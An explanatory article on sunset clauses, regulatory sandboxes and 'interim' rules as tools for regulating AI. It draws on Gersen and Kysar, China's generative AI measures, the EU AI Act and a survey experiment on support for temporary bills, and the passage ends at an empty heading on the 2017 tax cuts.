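# Sunset clauses, regulatory sandboxes and temporary rules for AI

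## What makes a rule temporary

A temporary rule is a law, regulation or exemption that ends on a set date unless renewed. Legislatures have used such rules for centuries in fields such as taxation, bankruptcy and military spending. Lawmakers now use or propose them for artificial intelligence, which can change faster than a statute. The best-known kind is the sunset clause, which puts an expiry date on a law. Another is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which selected firms test a product for a limited time, with legal guidance, relief from some rules, or both.

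Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the group changes as new models come out. Regulators fear that a strict rule based on a wrong guess may hold back useful products for years, but also that a weak or missing rule may leave people exposed to a harm that no later law can reverse. An expiry date changes which of these errors follows if nobody acts, though either can still happen.

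### Who has to act

An ordinary law stays in force until the legislature repeals it, whereas a temporary law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) treats this default as the only formal difference. In the US Congress, renewal and repeal both require passage by the House of Representatives and the Senate, plus either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

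An expiry date favours whoever would be content to see a rule end. Suppose the House wants to keep a rule on AI testing, the Senate wants to end it, and neither will give way. A permanent rule would survive because the Senate cannot repeal it alone, but a rule with an expiry date would end because the House cannot renew it alone. Gersen points out that blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law, and that blocking a renewal in the final year takes less political effort than winning an early repeal.

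The size of that advantage depends on who may renew the rule. A ministry or a city government can often extend its own measure without persuading a second chamber, which makes an expiry date a much weaker limit. A measure can also end before its expiry date. Congress set the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 to expire after about five years but repealed it after three.

### From army funding to financial technology

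The argument over defaults dates back to the founding of the United States. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended that limit in Federalist 26, one of the essays that urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. Gersen finds two arguments in the essay. The first is that members of Congress would have to deliberate on a standing army at least once every two years and then vote in front of their constituents. The second is that each vote would give the opposition party a chance to warn the public if the majority was going too far.

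Gersen tests this reasoning by comparing a permanent statute that raises military spending by 10% a year with a series of one-year statutes that each raise it by 10%, so that total spending is the same. Hamilton's view implies that a majority acting against the public interest would find it harder to keep passing the one-year statutes, which Gersen considers plausible but far from certain. A later Congress might well repeal a plainly harmful permanent law anyway. Members may also pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, and examine it less closely when it comes up for renewal. If they do, the result is renewal by default, the routine extension of a temporary rule without seriously reassessing whether it works.

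In 1789 the First Congress had much the same dispute over the Impost Act, a tax on imports. Some members thought an expiry date unnecessary, since a future Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison argued that a revenue law with no time limit offended republican principles, and his proposal for an expiry date won. Thomas Tudor Tucker of South Carolina wanted one in virtually every statute.

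In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, because no generation may bind the next. Madison replied that nobody can say where one generation ends and another begins, and that each approaching expiry would bring instability and faction. His second objection still applies to some extent to expiry dates on ordinary laws, because firms have to make plans that extend past those dates.

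These early examples mostly concerned one law at a time. In the 1970s, American reformers, notably the citizens' group Common Cause, wanted expiry dates for whole classes of agencies and regulations. The first state passed such a law in 1976 and about half the states eventually had one, but enthusiasm faded quickly once legislators saw how much the reviews cost. Congress debated a federal version but never passed it.

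Regulatory sandboxes began in finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tightened financial supervision just as start-ups were introducing digital payment services and automated investment advice. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016, letting firms try new products under supervision with temporary relief from certain requirements (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*). More than 70 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes by the early 2020s. The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, requires every member state to set up at least one for AI. A sandbox puts a time limit on an exemption from regulation, whereas the American state laws of the 1970s put one on the regulation itself.

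### What happens if nobody acts

The table lists the main devices, with an ordinary law for comparison. The last column gives the fallback law, meaning the law that applies after a temporary rule or exemption ends. Where nothing ends, the column gives the law that continues or begins.

| Device | What it does | If nobody acts | Law that then applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Sets a rule with no end date | The rule stays | The rule itself |
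| Sunset clause | Ends a law, rule or agency on a set date unless someone with the power to do so renews it | The rule lapses | Older or more general law on the subject, if there is any |
| General sunset law | Puts expiry dates on a whole class of rules or agencies | Each one lapses on its own date | Older or more general law, rule by rule |
| Conditional sunset | Makes expiry depend on a stated event or finding | Depends on the wording | The rule itself, or the older law |
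| Review clause | Requires an evaluation of a law by a set date | The rule stays | The rule itself |
| Regulatory sandbox | Lets selected firms test a product under supervision for a limited time | The test period ends, and any relief with it | The ordinary rules, in full |
| Waiver | Lets a named firm disregard or modify a specified rule for a limited time | The permission ends | The specified rule, which binds the firm again |
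| Moratorium | Bans the making or enforcing of a type of rule, usually for a fixed time | The ban ends | Any suspended rules; new ones still need enacting |
| Postponed start date | Delays the day on which duties in an enacted law begin | The duties begin | The new law; until that day, the existing one |

Legislative inaction can therefore loosen or tighten regulation. Firms have fewer duties when a safety rule expires under a sunset clause, and more when a waiver expires. Knowing only that an AI measure is "temporary" is not enough to tell whether a deadlocked legislature would leave the public with more protection or less.

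The simplest case is the plain sunset clause, which sets a fixed end date. Congress created the Federal Energy Administration, an agency of the oil-crisis years, through a 1974 act that was due to expire on 30 June 1976, and later moved the date to the end of 1977. A conditional sunset needs more careful drafting, because a small change of wording can reverse the default. Suppose AI developers must file safety reports. If the duty ends once an independent evaluation finds the reports useless, it continues when nobody commissions the evaluation. If the duty ends unless an evaluation finds the reports useful, it lapses when nobody commissions one.

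Moratoriums vary in what they block. In 1998 Congress barred the states from taxing internet access, using preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Congress then extended the ban, which the record of Senate debates in 2003 describes as a "supposedly temporary law". Had the ban lapsed, the states would have regained the power to tax, but a state with no such tax on its books would still have had to pass one. When a ban on enforcement ends, by contrast, officials can apply the suspended rule again that day because it already exists.

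When a legislature postpones a law's start date, the law takes effect on the new date without any further decision. The EU's "Digital Omnibus on AI" of July 2026 moved the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, the permitted category with the heaviest obligations, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. The obligations will begin on those dates unless European lawmakers legislate again to delay them.

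The word "sandbox" causes confusion because software engineers use it for an isolated computing environment, where a program can run without affecting the rest of the machine. A regulatory sandbox is an arrangement between a firm and an authority, and real customers may well be using the product in it. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish similarly between an AI regulatory sandbox, where a developer works directly with the competent authority, and an "AI technical sandbox", which provides tools for testing a system outside the formal legal framework. A company gains no legal relief by testing in a technical sandbox, however many tests it runs.

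A regulatory sandbox does not always exempt participants from rules. The EU version offers guidance and supervised testing, and under some conditions it temporarily exempts firms from duties such as documentation or logging. Firms remain liable for their systems, and those that receive only guidance have the same legal duties throughout their time in the sandbox.

### China's "interim" measures

A rule can be labelled temporary even if its text contains no expiry date. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which bind firms that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A side-by-side comparison by the law firm Han Kun (汉坤律师事务所), *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the regulators added "interim" to the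 title after the April draft.

The measures have no end date and no deadline for review. The full translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, is titled *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) and has 24 articles. The last article sets the start date, 15 August 2023. The closest to a review clause is article 16, which requires the responsible departments to improve their regulatory methods but sets no deadline. In terms of the table, this is an ordinary rule, and officials treat it as one. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published details of 72 more AI services and 49 applications that had registered under the measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

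Chinese regulators often use "interim" for a first attempt that they expect a higher-ranking law to replace. China does not yet have such a law for AI. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law firm's guide, describes a collection of separate rules with no single comprehensive statute. In July 2026 the national planning agency spoke of speeding up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所).

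A national Chinese regulation labelled "interim" can stay in force for more than thirty years. According to Diacron Group's *China* (2026), the country's interim regulations on value-added tax had been in force since 1993 when a permanent law replaced them on 1 January 2026. NPC Observer's *Value-Added Tax Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page that tracks the bill, lists the replacement among the top-category projects of four successive five-year legislative plans. One tax regulation is a weak basis for predicting what will happen to an AI rule.

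The word "interim" can set a real deadline in Chinese local government rules. *上海市行政规范性文件管理规定* (2019), issued by Shanghai's municipal government (上海市人民政府), makes the city's administrative documents lapse automatically when their term ends unless they are extended. The term is normally no more than five years, or ten at most if a document carries out a higher law or policy and the drafters give reasons. A document with "interim" or "trial" in its title is limited to two years, even if it states no expiry date. The issuing body must assess a document three months before it expires and may normally extend it once; any further extension needs a full justification. This general sunset law does not apply to national measures. If it did, the interim generative AI measures would have lapsed in August 2025 unless extended.

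Firms have good reason to ignore the "interim" label. Another set of interim measures, on AI services that imitate human personalities for sustained emotional interaction, took effect on 15 July 2026. China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) describes how two of China's leading consumer AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, moved to switch off their customised agents as the date approached. Doubao told users that from 15 October they would no longer be able to view or retrieve the related data in the app. Those users may not get their conversations back even if regulators later soften the rule.

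### A review that nobody acts on

A review clause sets a date for reconsidering a rule, but the rule does not expire on that date. US law, for example, requires the Federal Communications Commission to review its rules for telecommunications providers in every even-numbered year, starting in 1998, and to determine whether competition has made any of them unnecessary. Each rule stays in force until someone repeals or changes it.

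Suppose an AI law requires an independent evaluation after three years. The evaluators report on time that the law does not work, but the legislature never debates the report. The law still binds firms, and everyone has complied with the clause because it required only an evaluation. Such a law is permanent, even if its sponsors firmly promised to revisit it. Its critics have better evidence but still need a majority to repeal it.

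Drafters can put more pressure on a legislature without setting an expiry date. A bill that Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in 1979 would have had the president send Congress recommendations on one group of agencies after another, on a fixed schedule. If the responsible committees did nothing for a year, the proposals would have gone automatically to a floor vote in each house. Committees could not have blocked the proposals by ignoring them, but an agency would still have survived if the vote failed. Under a sunset clause, an agency survives only if the legislature votes to keep it. But an expiry date alone can force legislators to vote when nobody has gathered any evidence for them to consider.

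## Deciding whether a rule should expire

Lawmakers who regulate a new technology usually know little about it at first and can expect to learn more later. Being able to change a decision after learning more has value, which is called option value. Every law has some option value because a later legislature can repeal it. An expiry date is worth adding only if it makes the legislature more likely to drop a bad rule, and by enough to justify the risk of losing a good one.

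### Acting now and deciding again later

James Madison made an early version of the argument in April 1789, when the House of Representatives was debating import duties. He preferred a "temporary expedient" that would raise money at once, leaving a complete system of duties to protect American manufacturers until Congress knew more about the state of manufacturing. In the speech, reprinted in the University of Chicago Press's *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 1*, he warned that the spring trading ships would come and go untaxed if Congress worked out the full system first. According to *Birth of the Nation*, George Washington University's history of the First Congress, disputes over molasses and over countries without a trade treaty slowed the bill, which did not become law until 4 July.

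Gersen turns the same idea into a general theory of decisions made in stages. A legislature acts on what it knows, then decides again when the law is about to expire. By then it should know at least as much as before, so if policy depended only on evidence, two decisions would find the best policy more often than one. The claim applies to questions that facts can settle, such as whether an AI system helps amateurs make weapons. More data may not settle how much privacy people should give up for safety, because that is partly a question of values.

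The benefit of an expiry date also depends on how likely the first decision is to be wrong. If the legislature probably chose well, it mainly adds a second vote and gives opponents an easy chance to end a sound law.

Venture capital investors similarly pay a start-up in instalments so that they can stop if the business disappoints, and the founders have to show progress to get the next payment. Gersen notes, however, that legislators may find it harder than investors to specify milestones in advance.

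An expiry date also changes when legislators do the work of deciding. Gersen separates the effort of enacting a law from the effort of maintaining it, meaning the later work of defending, amending or attacking it. A temporary law probably takes less effort to enact. It also takes less effort to maintain at first, because opponents can wait for the renewal vote, but supporters have to pass the law again at the end of the term. The total effort may be higher or lower than for a permanent law, but more of it falls on a later legislature. A ten-year term postpones less of the conflict, since interest groups will treat the law as permanent until the expiry date is near.

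Third, a temporary law lets politicians respond to public panic without committing themselves for long. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a frightening event, voters may therefore demand more regulation than the danger justifies. Roger Noll and James Krier had earlier suggested that slow administrative procedures could hold politicians back until the alarm passed. Gersen doubts that politicians can resist the pressure, and thinks they may be right to give in, because the public may have worried too little before the event. If the law is temporary, the second vote comes when the fear may have faded, although the expiry date does not itself make anyone's beliefs more accurate.

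Gersen adds that expiry dates should make lobbyists more honest. Firms often know more about their products than legislators do and may have reasons to hide what they know. If a law comes up for renewal, the same lobbyists have to return, and legislators can punish those who misled them the first time.

### How much legislators learn

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues for the opposite presumption, drawing mainly on US tax law. Kysar thinks better information does little good if legislators vote according to their existing positions or the wishes of organised groups. Gersen accepts that this happens. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers. But Congress also let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. These cases show that legislators sometimes ignore evidence, but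 the record of general sunset laws provides better data on how often they renew by default.

A temporary rule can also produce misleading evidence about itself. Suppose a two-year rule requires AI developers to build systems for reporting accidents. Developers who expect the rule to lapse may build the cheapest system they can. The reports will then be poor, and the legislature may conclude that reporting is useless. Temporary benefits, by contrast, look more effective than permanent ones would be, because people rush to use them before they end. Gersen points out that the legislature is then inclined to make the wrong decision about whether to extend a measure.

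Gersen concludes that expiry dates work better when the useful evidence comes from sources other than the regulated firms' behaviour, such as scientific research. For an AI rule, independent tests of what models can do would probably be a safer basis for renewal than compliance records. Before choosing a date, a drafter could therefore ask what evidence will exist by then that does not depend on how seriously firms took the rule.

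Kysar is also sceptical about honest lobbying, because frequent contact may bring legislators so close to an interest group that they serve it regardless of the evidence. A case Gersen examines lends this doubt some support. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, stopped covering terrorism. The insurance industry asked for federal support, and in late 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which made the government share large losses for three years.

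The prospect of a renewal vote did not make industry witnesses candid with Congress. They testified that private insurers could cover natural disasters on their own, but not terrorism. Insurers had needed government help with disasters at various times over the previous fifty years, and had sought similar federal backing for disaster losses in each of the three preceding Congresses. Gersen calls this "something of an embarrassment" for that part of the theory.

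The Act's timing also weakens the argument about panic. The industry had predicted a crisis on 1 January 2002, but Congress passed the Act almost a year later, when the reinsurance market had already recovered considerably and people had had time to calm down. But Congress took only six weeks after the attacks to pass the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers and set about half of those powers to expire in 2005. Protection against panic is therefore most useful where lawmakers can act within weeks.

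Kysar's more basic objection is that human psychology can also lead to too little regulation. People tend to dismiss evidence against what they already believe. They dislike a sure loss, such as the cost of complying with a rule, more than an uncertain loss of equal expected value, and they give too much weight to losses that come soon. A hazard often becomes known only after a product is in wide use, and by then the new rule may seem more threatening than the product. Lawmakers struggled for decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If the public underreacts, the first law will probably be too weak, and an expiry date may then remove it.

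Choosing the expiry date is also difficult. Ideally, a law would expire when its burdens start to outweigh its benefits, but nobody can identify that moment in advance. Legislators can repeal a permanent law whenever the evidence justifies it. Interest groups will also lobby over how long temporary laws last and which laws should be temporary. Kysar notes that a presumption in favour of temporary laws for "new risks" would give these groups a reason to argue about what counts as new.

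### Relying on repeal

Lawmakers can repeal a law that has no expiry date, but they may take years to do so. Kysar's example of repeal is a ban on travel to the United States by foreigners with HIV. Congress wrote the ban into statute in 1993 and removed it in 2008, after scientists had agreed that such travel posed no health risk. With a five-year term, Congress would have had to vote in 1998 and 2003 to keep the ban, though it might well have renewed it both times.

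A newspaper of 1 August 1789, held in the Georgia Historic Newspapers archive, reported a more exact version of Elbridge Gerry's answer that a president or a single chamber could block a repeal. In that version, the president and one third of the Senate could keep the import tax in force, however oppressive it became. A president can veto a repeal, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override the veto, so a president who wants to keep a law needs the support of only slightly more than a third of one chamber, or 34 votes in today's Senate of 100 members.

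The same president and the same 34 senators can also block a renewal, so the argument supports an expiry date only if being stuck with a bad law would be worse than losing a good one. Opponents of a permanent import tax had reason to think so, because they feared it would give the president an income outside the control of the people's representatives. Someone who worries about a gap in safety rules could accept Gerry's point about vetoes and still prefer a permanent law.

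Kysar accepts that letting a rule lapse is easier than repealing it, so the dispute is about how often legislatures let bad rules lapse and how often they lose good ones.

### An illustration with two periods

An example with invented numbers shows how these chances combine. A legislature adopts a rule against a suspected risk, and the rule applies throughout the first period whether it is permanent or temporary. By the second period, the rule is needed if the risk is real and needless otherwise. The permanent and temporary versions differ only in whether the rule is still in force in the second period.

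| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the risk is real | 0.2 |
| c | Cost of keeping a needless rule | 10 |
| D | Net harm of losing a needed rule | Left open |
| r | Chance that the legislature repeals a needless permanent rule | 0.3 |
| t | Chance that the legislature renews a needless temporary rule | 0.5 |
| s | Chance that the legislature renews a needed temporary rule | 0.8 |

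D is the harm from losing the rule minus the compliance costs that firms save. It depends heavily on the fallback law. If general product safety law would prevent most of the harm, D is small even when the risk is serious.

Assume that the legislature never repeals a needed permanent rule. A permanent rule then causes a loss only if the risk is not real and the legislature fails to repeal the rule. The expected loss is:

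(1 − p)(1 − r)c

With the values in the table, that is 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6.

A temporary rule can cause a loss in two ways. The legislature may let a needed rule lapse, or it may renew a needless one. The expected loss is:

p(1 − s)D + (1 − p)tc

Expiry is better if this second amount is smaller than the first. Subtracting (1 − p)tc from both sides gives the condition:

p(1 − s)D < (1 − p)(1 − r − t)c

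The left side is the expected harm from losing needed rules, and the right side is the expected saving from ending needless rules that would otherwise have survived. With the values in the table, the condition becomes 0.04D < 1.6, so expiry is better only if D is below 40, which means that losing a needed rule does less than four times as much harm as keeping a needless one. If the legislature renewed only one needless rule in ten, t would be 0.1 and the limit on D would rise to 120.

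Expiry has no advantage once t reaches 1 − r, which is 0.7 here, because a needless rule is then as likely to survive with an expiry date as without one. The date removes no extra needless rules and may still remove good ones, so it cannot be the better choice, however small D is. Renewal by default can therefore defeat the purpose of an expiry date even if legislatures let some needless rules lapse.

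Gersen and Kysar disagree largely about s and t. If legislators learn during the first period and act on what they learn, as Gersen hopes, s will be high and t low. If they vote for reasons unrelated to whether the rule works, as Kysar fears, s and t will be about equal. If both are 0.5, the limit on D falls from 40 to 16, even though the legislature renews needless rules no more often than before.

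Changing the other values shows what else matters:

| Change from the first example | Expiry is better only if D is below |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Needless rules renewed less often (t = 0.1) | 120 |
| Needed rules renewed more reliably (s = 0.95) | 160 |
| Risk more likely to be real (p = 0.5) | 10 |
| Risk less likely to be real (p = 0.05) | 190 |

In this example, raising the chance of renewing a needed rule from 80% to 95% helps more than cutting the chance of renewing a needless one from 50% to 10%. Protecting good rules from accidental lapse can do as much to make an expiry date acceptable as removing needless rules, which people who distrust regulation tend to focus on. The table also suggests that expiry dates suit rules based only on suspicion better than rules based on strong evidence. A catastrophe would make D very large, which would rule out an expiry date unless a needed rule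 were almost certain to be renewed.

Legislatures sometimes repeal laws that people need, perhaps after an election or under pressure from industry. The calculation assumes they don't, which favours the permanent rule. If a needed permanent rule had a 5% chance of repeal, the limit on D would rise from 40 to about 53.

In the example, an expiry date can add at most 5.6 in option value. That is the full expected loss from a permanent rule, which a legislature would avoid by renewing every needed rule and no needless one. If it also renewed half of the needless rules, the saving would fall to 1.6.

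### Costs outside the example

The condition leaves out harm in the first period because the example assumes it is the same for both versions, but that harm may be the most important. An expiry date cannot stop a needless rule from driving a small company out of business before that date, or a rule that is too weak from letting people get hurt in the meantime. The assumption may also be wrong, since firms that expect a rule to lapse may comply less carefully.

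Any extra cost that only a temporary rule creates is added to the left side of the condition. If such costs average 1, a tenth of the cost of keeping a needless rule, the limit on D falls from 40 to 15. At 1.6, the temporary rule loses its advantage. In this example, fairly small extra costs are enough to make a permanent rule the better choice.

Temporary rules can make it harder for firms to plan. Kysar cites General Electric's annual report for 2007, which warned investors that a tax provision on foreign financial income would expire at the end of 2008, even though Congress had extended it all four times it had previously been due to expire. Congress has often renewed the US tax credit for research after it lapsed and backdated the renewal, but it never did so for spending between mid-1995 and mid-1996, so a company that had counted on the credit for that year went without it. An AI developer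 deciding whether to hire permanent safety staff to comply with a two-year rule would face similar doubts.

Some policies work only if people can rely on them. A state pension scheme that expired after ten years would be of little use to anyone planning for retirement. But permanent laws change too, and tax law changes constantly. With an expiry date, firms at least know when a change may come, whereas legislators can amend a permanent law at any time. That knowledge helps if the legislature decides early enough for firms to adjust, but Kysar observes that Congress has great difficulty renewing its temporary tax provisions on time, let alone early.

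Each renewal also takes up legislative time that could go to new problems. Both scholars cite a 1992 study by Christine DeGregorio, in which expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs. Lobbying costs recur as well, and some of the people involved profit from them. Kysar quotes a tax lobbyist who described telling clients that a permanent extension was a long shot, securing them one more year and then signing them up again.

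Short terms multiply these costs and make it more likely that a needed rule will be lost. A rule with a two-year term needs four renewals to last ten years, while a rule with a five-year term needs one. If the chance of renewal is 80% each time and the votes are independent, the five-year rule has an 80% chance of lasting the decade and the two-year rule only about 41%. A shorter term brings new evidence before the legislature sooner, but if the rule may be needed for a long time, the drafter has to make each renewal much more reliable.

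The example also allows only for keeping a rule or losing it, but legislators can amend a rule when they renew it. Congress did this with the terrorism insurance programme in 2005, raising the level of losses at which federal support began and setting a new expiry date. When renewal leads to useful amendments, an expiry date is worth more than the condition suggests.

Deadlock can have the opposite effect and bring back a law that few people want. Kysar illustrates this with the US tax on inherited estates, which Congress had repealed for 2010 only. Suppose most members wanted to exempt estates worth up to $3.5 million. If they could not agree on a bill in time, the older exemption of $1 million would return, although most of them liked it less than no tax at all.

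### Crises, experiments and lasting risks

Gersen favours temporary laws as the normal response to newly recognised risks. Kysar favours lasting laws in general but would relax that presumption for emergencies and experiments, so the two are closer in practice than their general positions suggest. In an emergency, lawmakers can tie the expiry date to the event. The need for the rule is likely to fade by itself, and the groups that supported it will find it harder to stay organised, so the legislature is less likely to renew the rule once it is no longer needed. In an experiment, a planned evaluation gives legislators a better chance of telling whether the rule is useful.

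Kysar objects most strongly to tax cuts that Congress makes temporary because a short term lowers their official cost. No outside event determines when such a tax cut should end, and nobody plans to learn anything before it does. Most of the evidence of repeated lobbying and routine extension comes from these tax cuts, so it may overstate the problem for safety rules, which are seldom made temporary for budgetary reasons. But an AI rule would have much in common with those tax cuts if its sponsors added an expiry date only to win the last few votes and had no plan to evaluate the rule.

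The two scholars still disagree about new risks that may last for decades and have no single event to mark their end, where the legislature may not have designed its first rule as an experiment. Many AI rules fit this description. For them, Gersen's presumption in favor of expiry is hard to accept unless there is some reason to expect that useful evidence will arrive before the expiry date and that the legislature will be able to pass a renewal if one is needed. If either is missing, a permanent rule with a duty to review it is usually safer, provided that keeping a needless rule would impose only a modest burden.

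## How an expiry date changes the vote on a law

Sponsors often add an expiry date because they need votes, whether or not anyone will learn much before the law ends. Opponents are more likely to accept a law that will lapse unless it is renewed, since they get a second chance to defeat it. Sponsors lose some certainty, but they may prefer a temporary law to none and expect the people who benefit from it to help them win a renewal.

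Both sides can think they have gained if they disagree about the chance of renewal, though at least one of them has misjudged the bargain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law benefits its supporters by 10 a year and harms its opponents by the same amount. If the law were permanent, the gain and the loss would each total 100 over ten years. With a five-year expiry date, only the first 50 is certain. Supporters who put the chance of a five-year renewal at 80% expect a total gain of 90, so they think they have given up 10. Opponents who put it at 40% expect a total loss of 70, so they think they have avoided 30.

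### A survey experiment

In *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (2022), Underhill and Ayres tested whether an expiry date makes people more willing to support a law they would otherwise oppose. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 US adults through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about one bill in Congress and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale.

The researchers randomly varied the bill's topic, slant and expiry terms, which produced 18 versions with about 91 readers each. The topic was either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The slant was liberal, neutral or conservative. On overdoses, for example, the liberal bill legalised supervised places to use drugs, the neutral one trained police officers and paramedics, and the conservative one raised the penalties for possession.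 The bill had no expiry date, a five-year sunset clause that Congress could renew, or a conditional sunset that ended the law after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked.

Across all the bills, expiry dates made almost no difference. The plain clause changed average support by −0.003 points and the conditional one by +0.056, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The averages for particular groups were less uniform:

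| Readers and bill | No expiry date | Plain sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, liberal bill | 4.75 | 4.49 | 4.68 |
| Everyone, neutral bill | 5.64 | 5.56 | 5.50 |
| Everyone, conservative bill | 3.54 | 3.87 | 3.92 |
| Liberals, conservative bill | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal bill | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals, liberal bill | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives, conservative bill | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

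Liberals' support for conservative bills rose by 0.55 points with a plain sunset clause and 0.63 with a conditional one, both statistically significant increases. Sunset clauses did not raise conservatives' support for liberal bills. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises. Even with an expiry date, the average liberal rated the conservative bills below the scale's midpoint of 4.

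The evidence for a difference between liberals and conservatives is weaker than the title suggests. With a plain sunset, the two groups' responses differ by about 0.7 points. The published standard errors imply a 95% range of about −0.2 to 1.7, so the difference could be due to chance. The result for the conditional sunset is nearly the same. Conservatives also rated conservative bills 0.4 to 0.6 points higher when they had an expiry date, although only the larger increase approached or reached significance, depending on the test. Both groups may simply have disliked these particular conservative bills less when they were temporary.

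Conservatives and liberals may have differed because they had different expectations of Congress. Participants who read a bill with either type of sunset estimated how likely Congress was to keep the law if research showed that it had failed. Conservatives gave an average of 3.60 on the seven-point scale and liberals 2.93. If Congress usually renews temporary laws by default, liberals were too confident that it would let a failed law expire. However, the researchers looked for explanations only after seeing the main result, so this one needs to be tested in a new study.

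Underhill and Ayres acknowledge several other limits. They ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, and the subgroups were small. Both topics had fairly liberal goals, so a study of border security might have produced a different pattern. The participants were also unusually well educated, with 77% reporting a four-year degree.

A more basic weakness is that the survey did not study legislators, who bargain repeatedly with the same colleagues, answer to parties and donors, and know how earlier expiry dates turned out. Nobody in the experiment offered participants an expiry date in return for a vote. Sunsets also did not measurably change how the most liberal Democrats viewed conservative bills or how the most conservative Republicans viewed liberal ones. If members of Congress resemble those participants more than the average one, an expiry date's effect on attitudes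 would probably win few votes from the other party by itself.

### Bills in Congress

Actual bills provide more direct evidence, but the effect of the expiry date is hard to isolate. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009), about 31% of which had some time limit. Underhill and Ayres report that 13% of the temporary bills in that study passed, compared with 5% of the permanent ones.

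The gap of eight percentage points does not show that expiry dates help bills pass, because Congress routinely sets time limits on spending programmes that it is likely to renew anyway. Sponsors may also add an expiry date because a bill is at risk of failing, which would make any benefit look smaller than it is.

Fagan and Bilgel tried to solve this problem by using the number of children each legislator had as an instrumental variable. Such a variable must influence whether a legislator adds an expiry date but have no other connection with whether the bill passes. Family size is unlikely to meet the second condition because it varies with age, religion and party, all of which may affect the bills a legislator sponsors and the legislator's influence in Congress. Fagan's thesis, *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, links lawmakers' age to their choice between temporary and permanent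 laws in some committees. Older members also tend to have more seniority, which can help them pass bills.

The estimated effects are also hard to reconcile with the raw passage rates. Fagan and Bilgel put the average effect of an expiry date at 60%, and the effect on bills that already had one at about 20%. The second figure cannot mean 20 percentage points, because only 13% of those bills passed. If both are relative increases, an expiry date would raise a typical 5% chance of passage to 8%. The thesis describes the results as "qualified support" for the theory that temporary laws face less opposition. The study shows that temporary bills passed more often in one Congress, but its method does not support a firm causal claim.

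### Who decides on renewal

The value of the bargain depends on who holds power when the law expires. Oh's *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) centres on uncertainty about renewal, because people's behaviour under a temporary law depends partly on whether they expect it to continue. It draws on the theory of pivotal politics, which explains legislation through the members whose votes complete the required majority. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so the pivotal member is often the 60th supporter, who may be far from the political centre.

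Suppose senators' preferred strictness for AI testing rules runs from 0 to 10. A temporary law sets the level at 6, and the fallback law sets it at 2. Each senator votes for the law closer to their own position, so those above 4 vote to renew. Renewal needs 60 votes, so it passes if the 60th most supportive senator is at 4.5. If an election replaces that senator with one at 3.5, the law lapses even though 59 senators still want it. A permanent law at 6 would have survived the same election, because its opponents would need 60 votes to repeal it.

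The fallback law also affects the result. If it were at 0 instead of 2, senators above 3 would vote to renew, including the new senator at 3.5, so the law would survive. Sponsors can make renewal more likely by choosing a fallback that the likely pivotal voter would dislike, but a more extreme fallback does more damage if renewal fails anyway.

Expectations about later votes can also affect the first one. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) models a legislature in which today's policy stays in force until enough later legislators vote to change it. Lawmakers in the model therefore vote in a more polarised way than their own views would suggest, especially if conditions change quickly or the institution requires broad agreement. An expiry date should reduce this polarisation, because the older law becomes the default again when the new one expires. A senator who supports an AI rule today but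 fears being unable to remove it later would have less reason to vote against it.

A senator who accepts a law because it will expire may be conceding more than the expiry date suggests, because a temporary law can create its own supporters. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, traces a large public subsidy that Congress adopted as a local answer to a temporary problem, and that grew in size and scope until it became extremely difficult to repeal. Fagan (2013), in *After the sunset*, argues that organisations may also go on behaving differently after a rule expires, even without enforcement. For example, an AI company that had built an incident-reporting system might keep it because customers had come to expect it.

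Supporters of a temporary law may have to make new concessions to renew it. Kysar notes that expiring tax breaks regularly need to be extended, which gives members of Congress a bill to which they can attach other tax proposals. Supporters then have to accept provisions they dislike or risk losing the law they want to keep.

### The 2017 tax cuts

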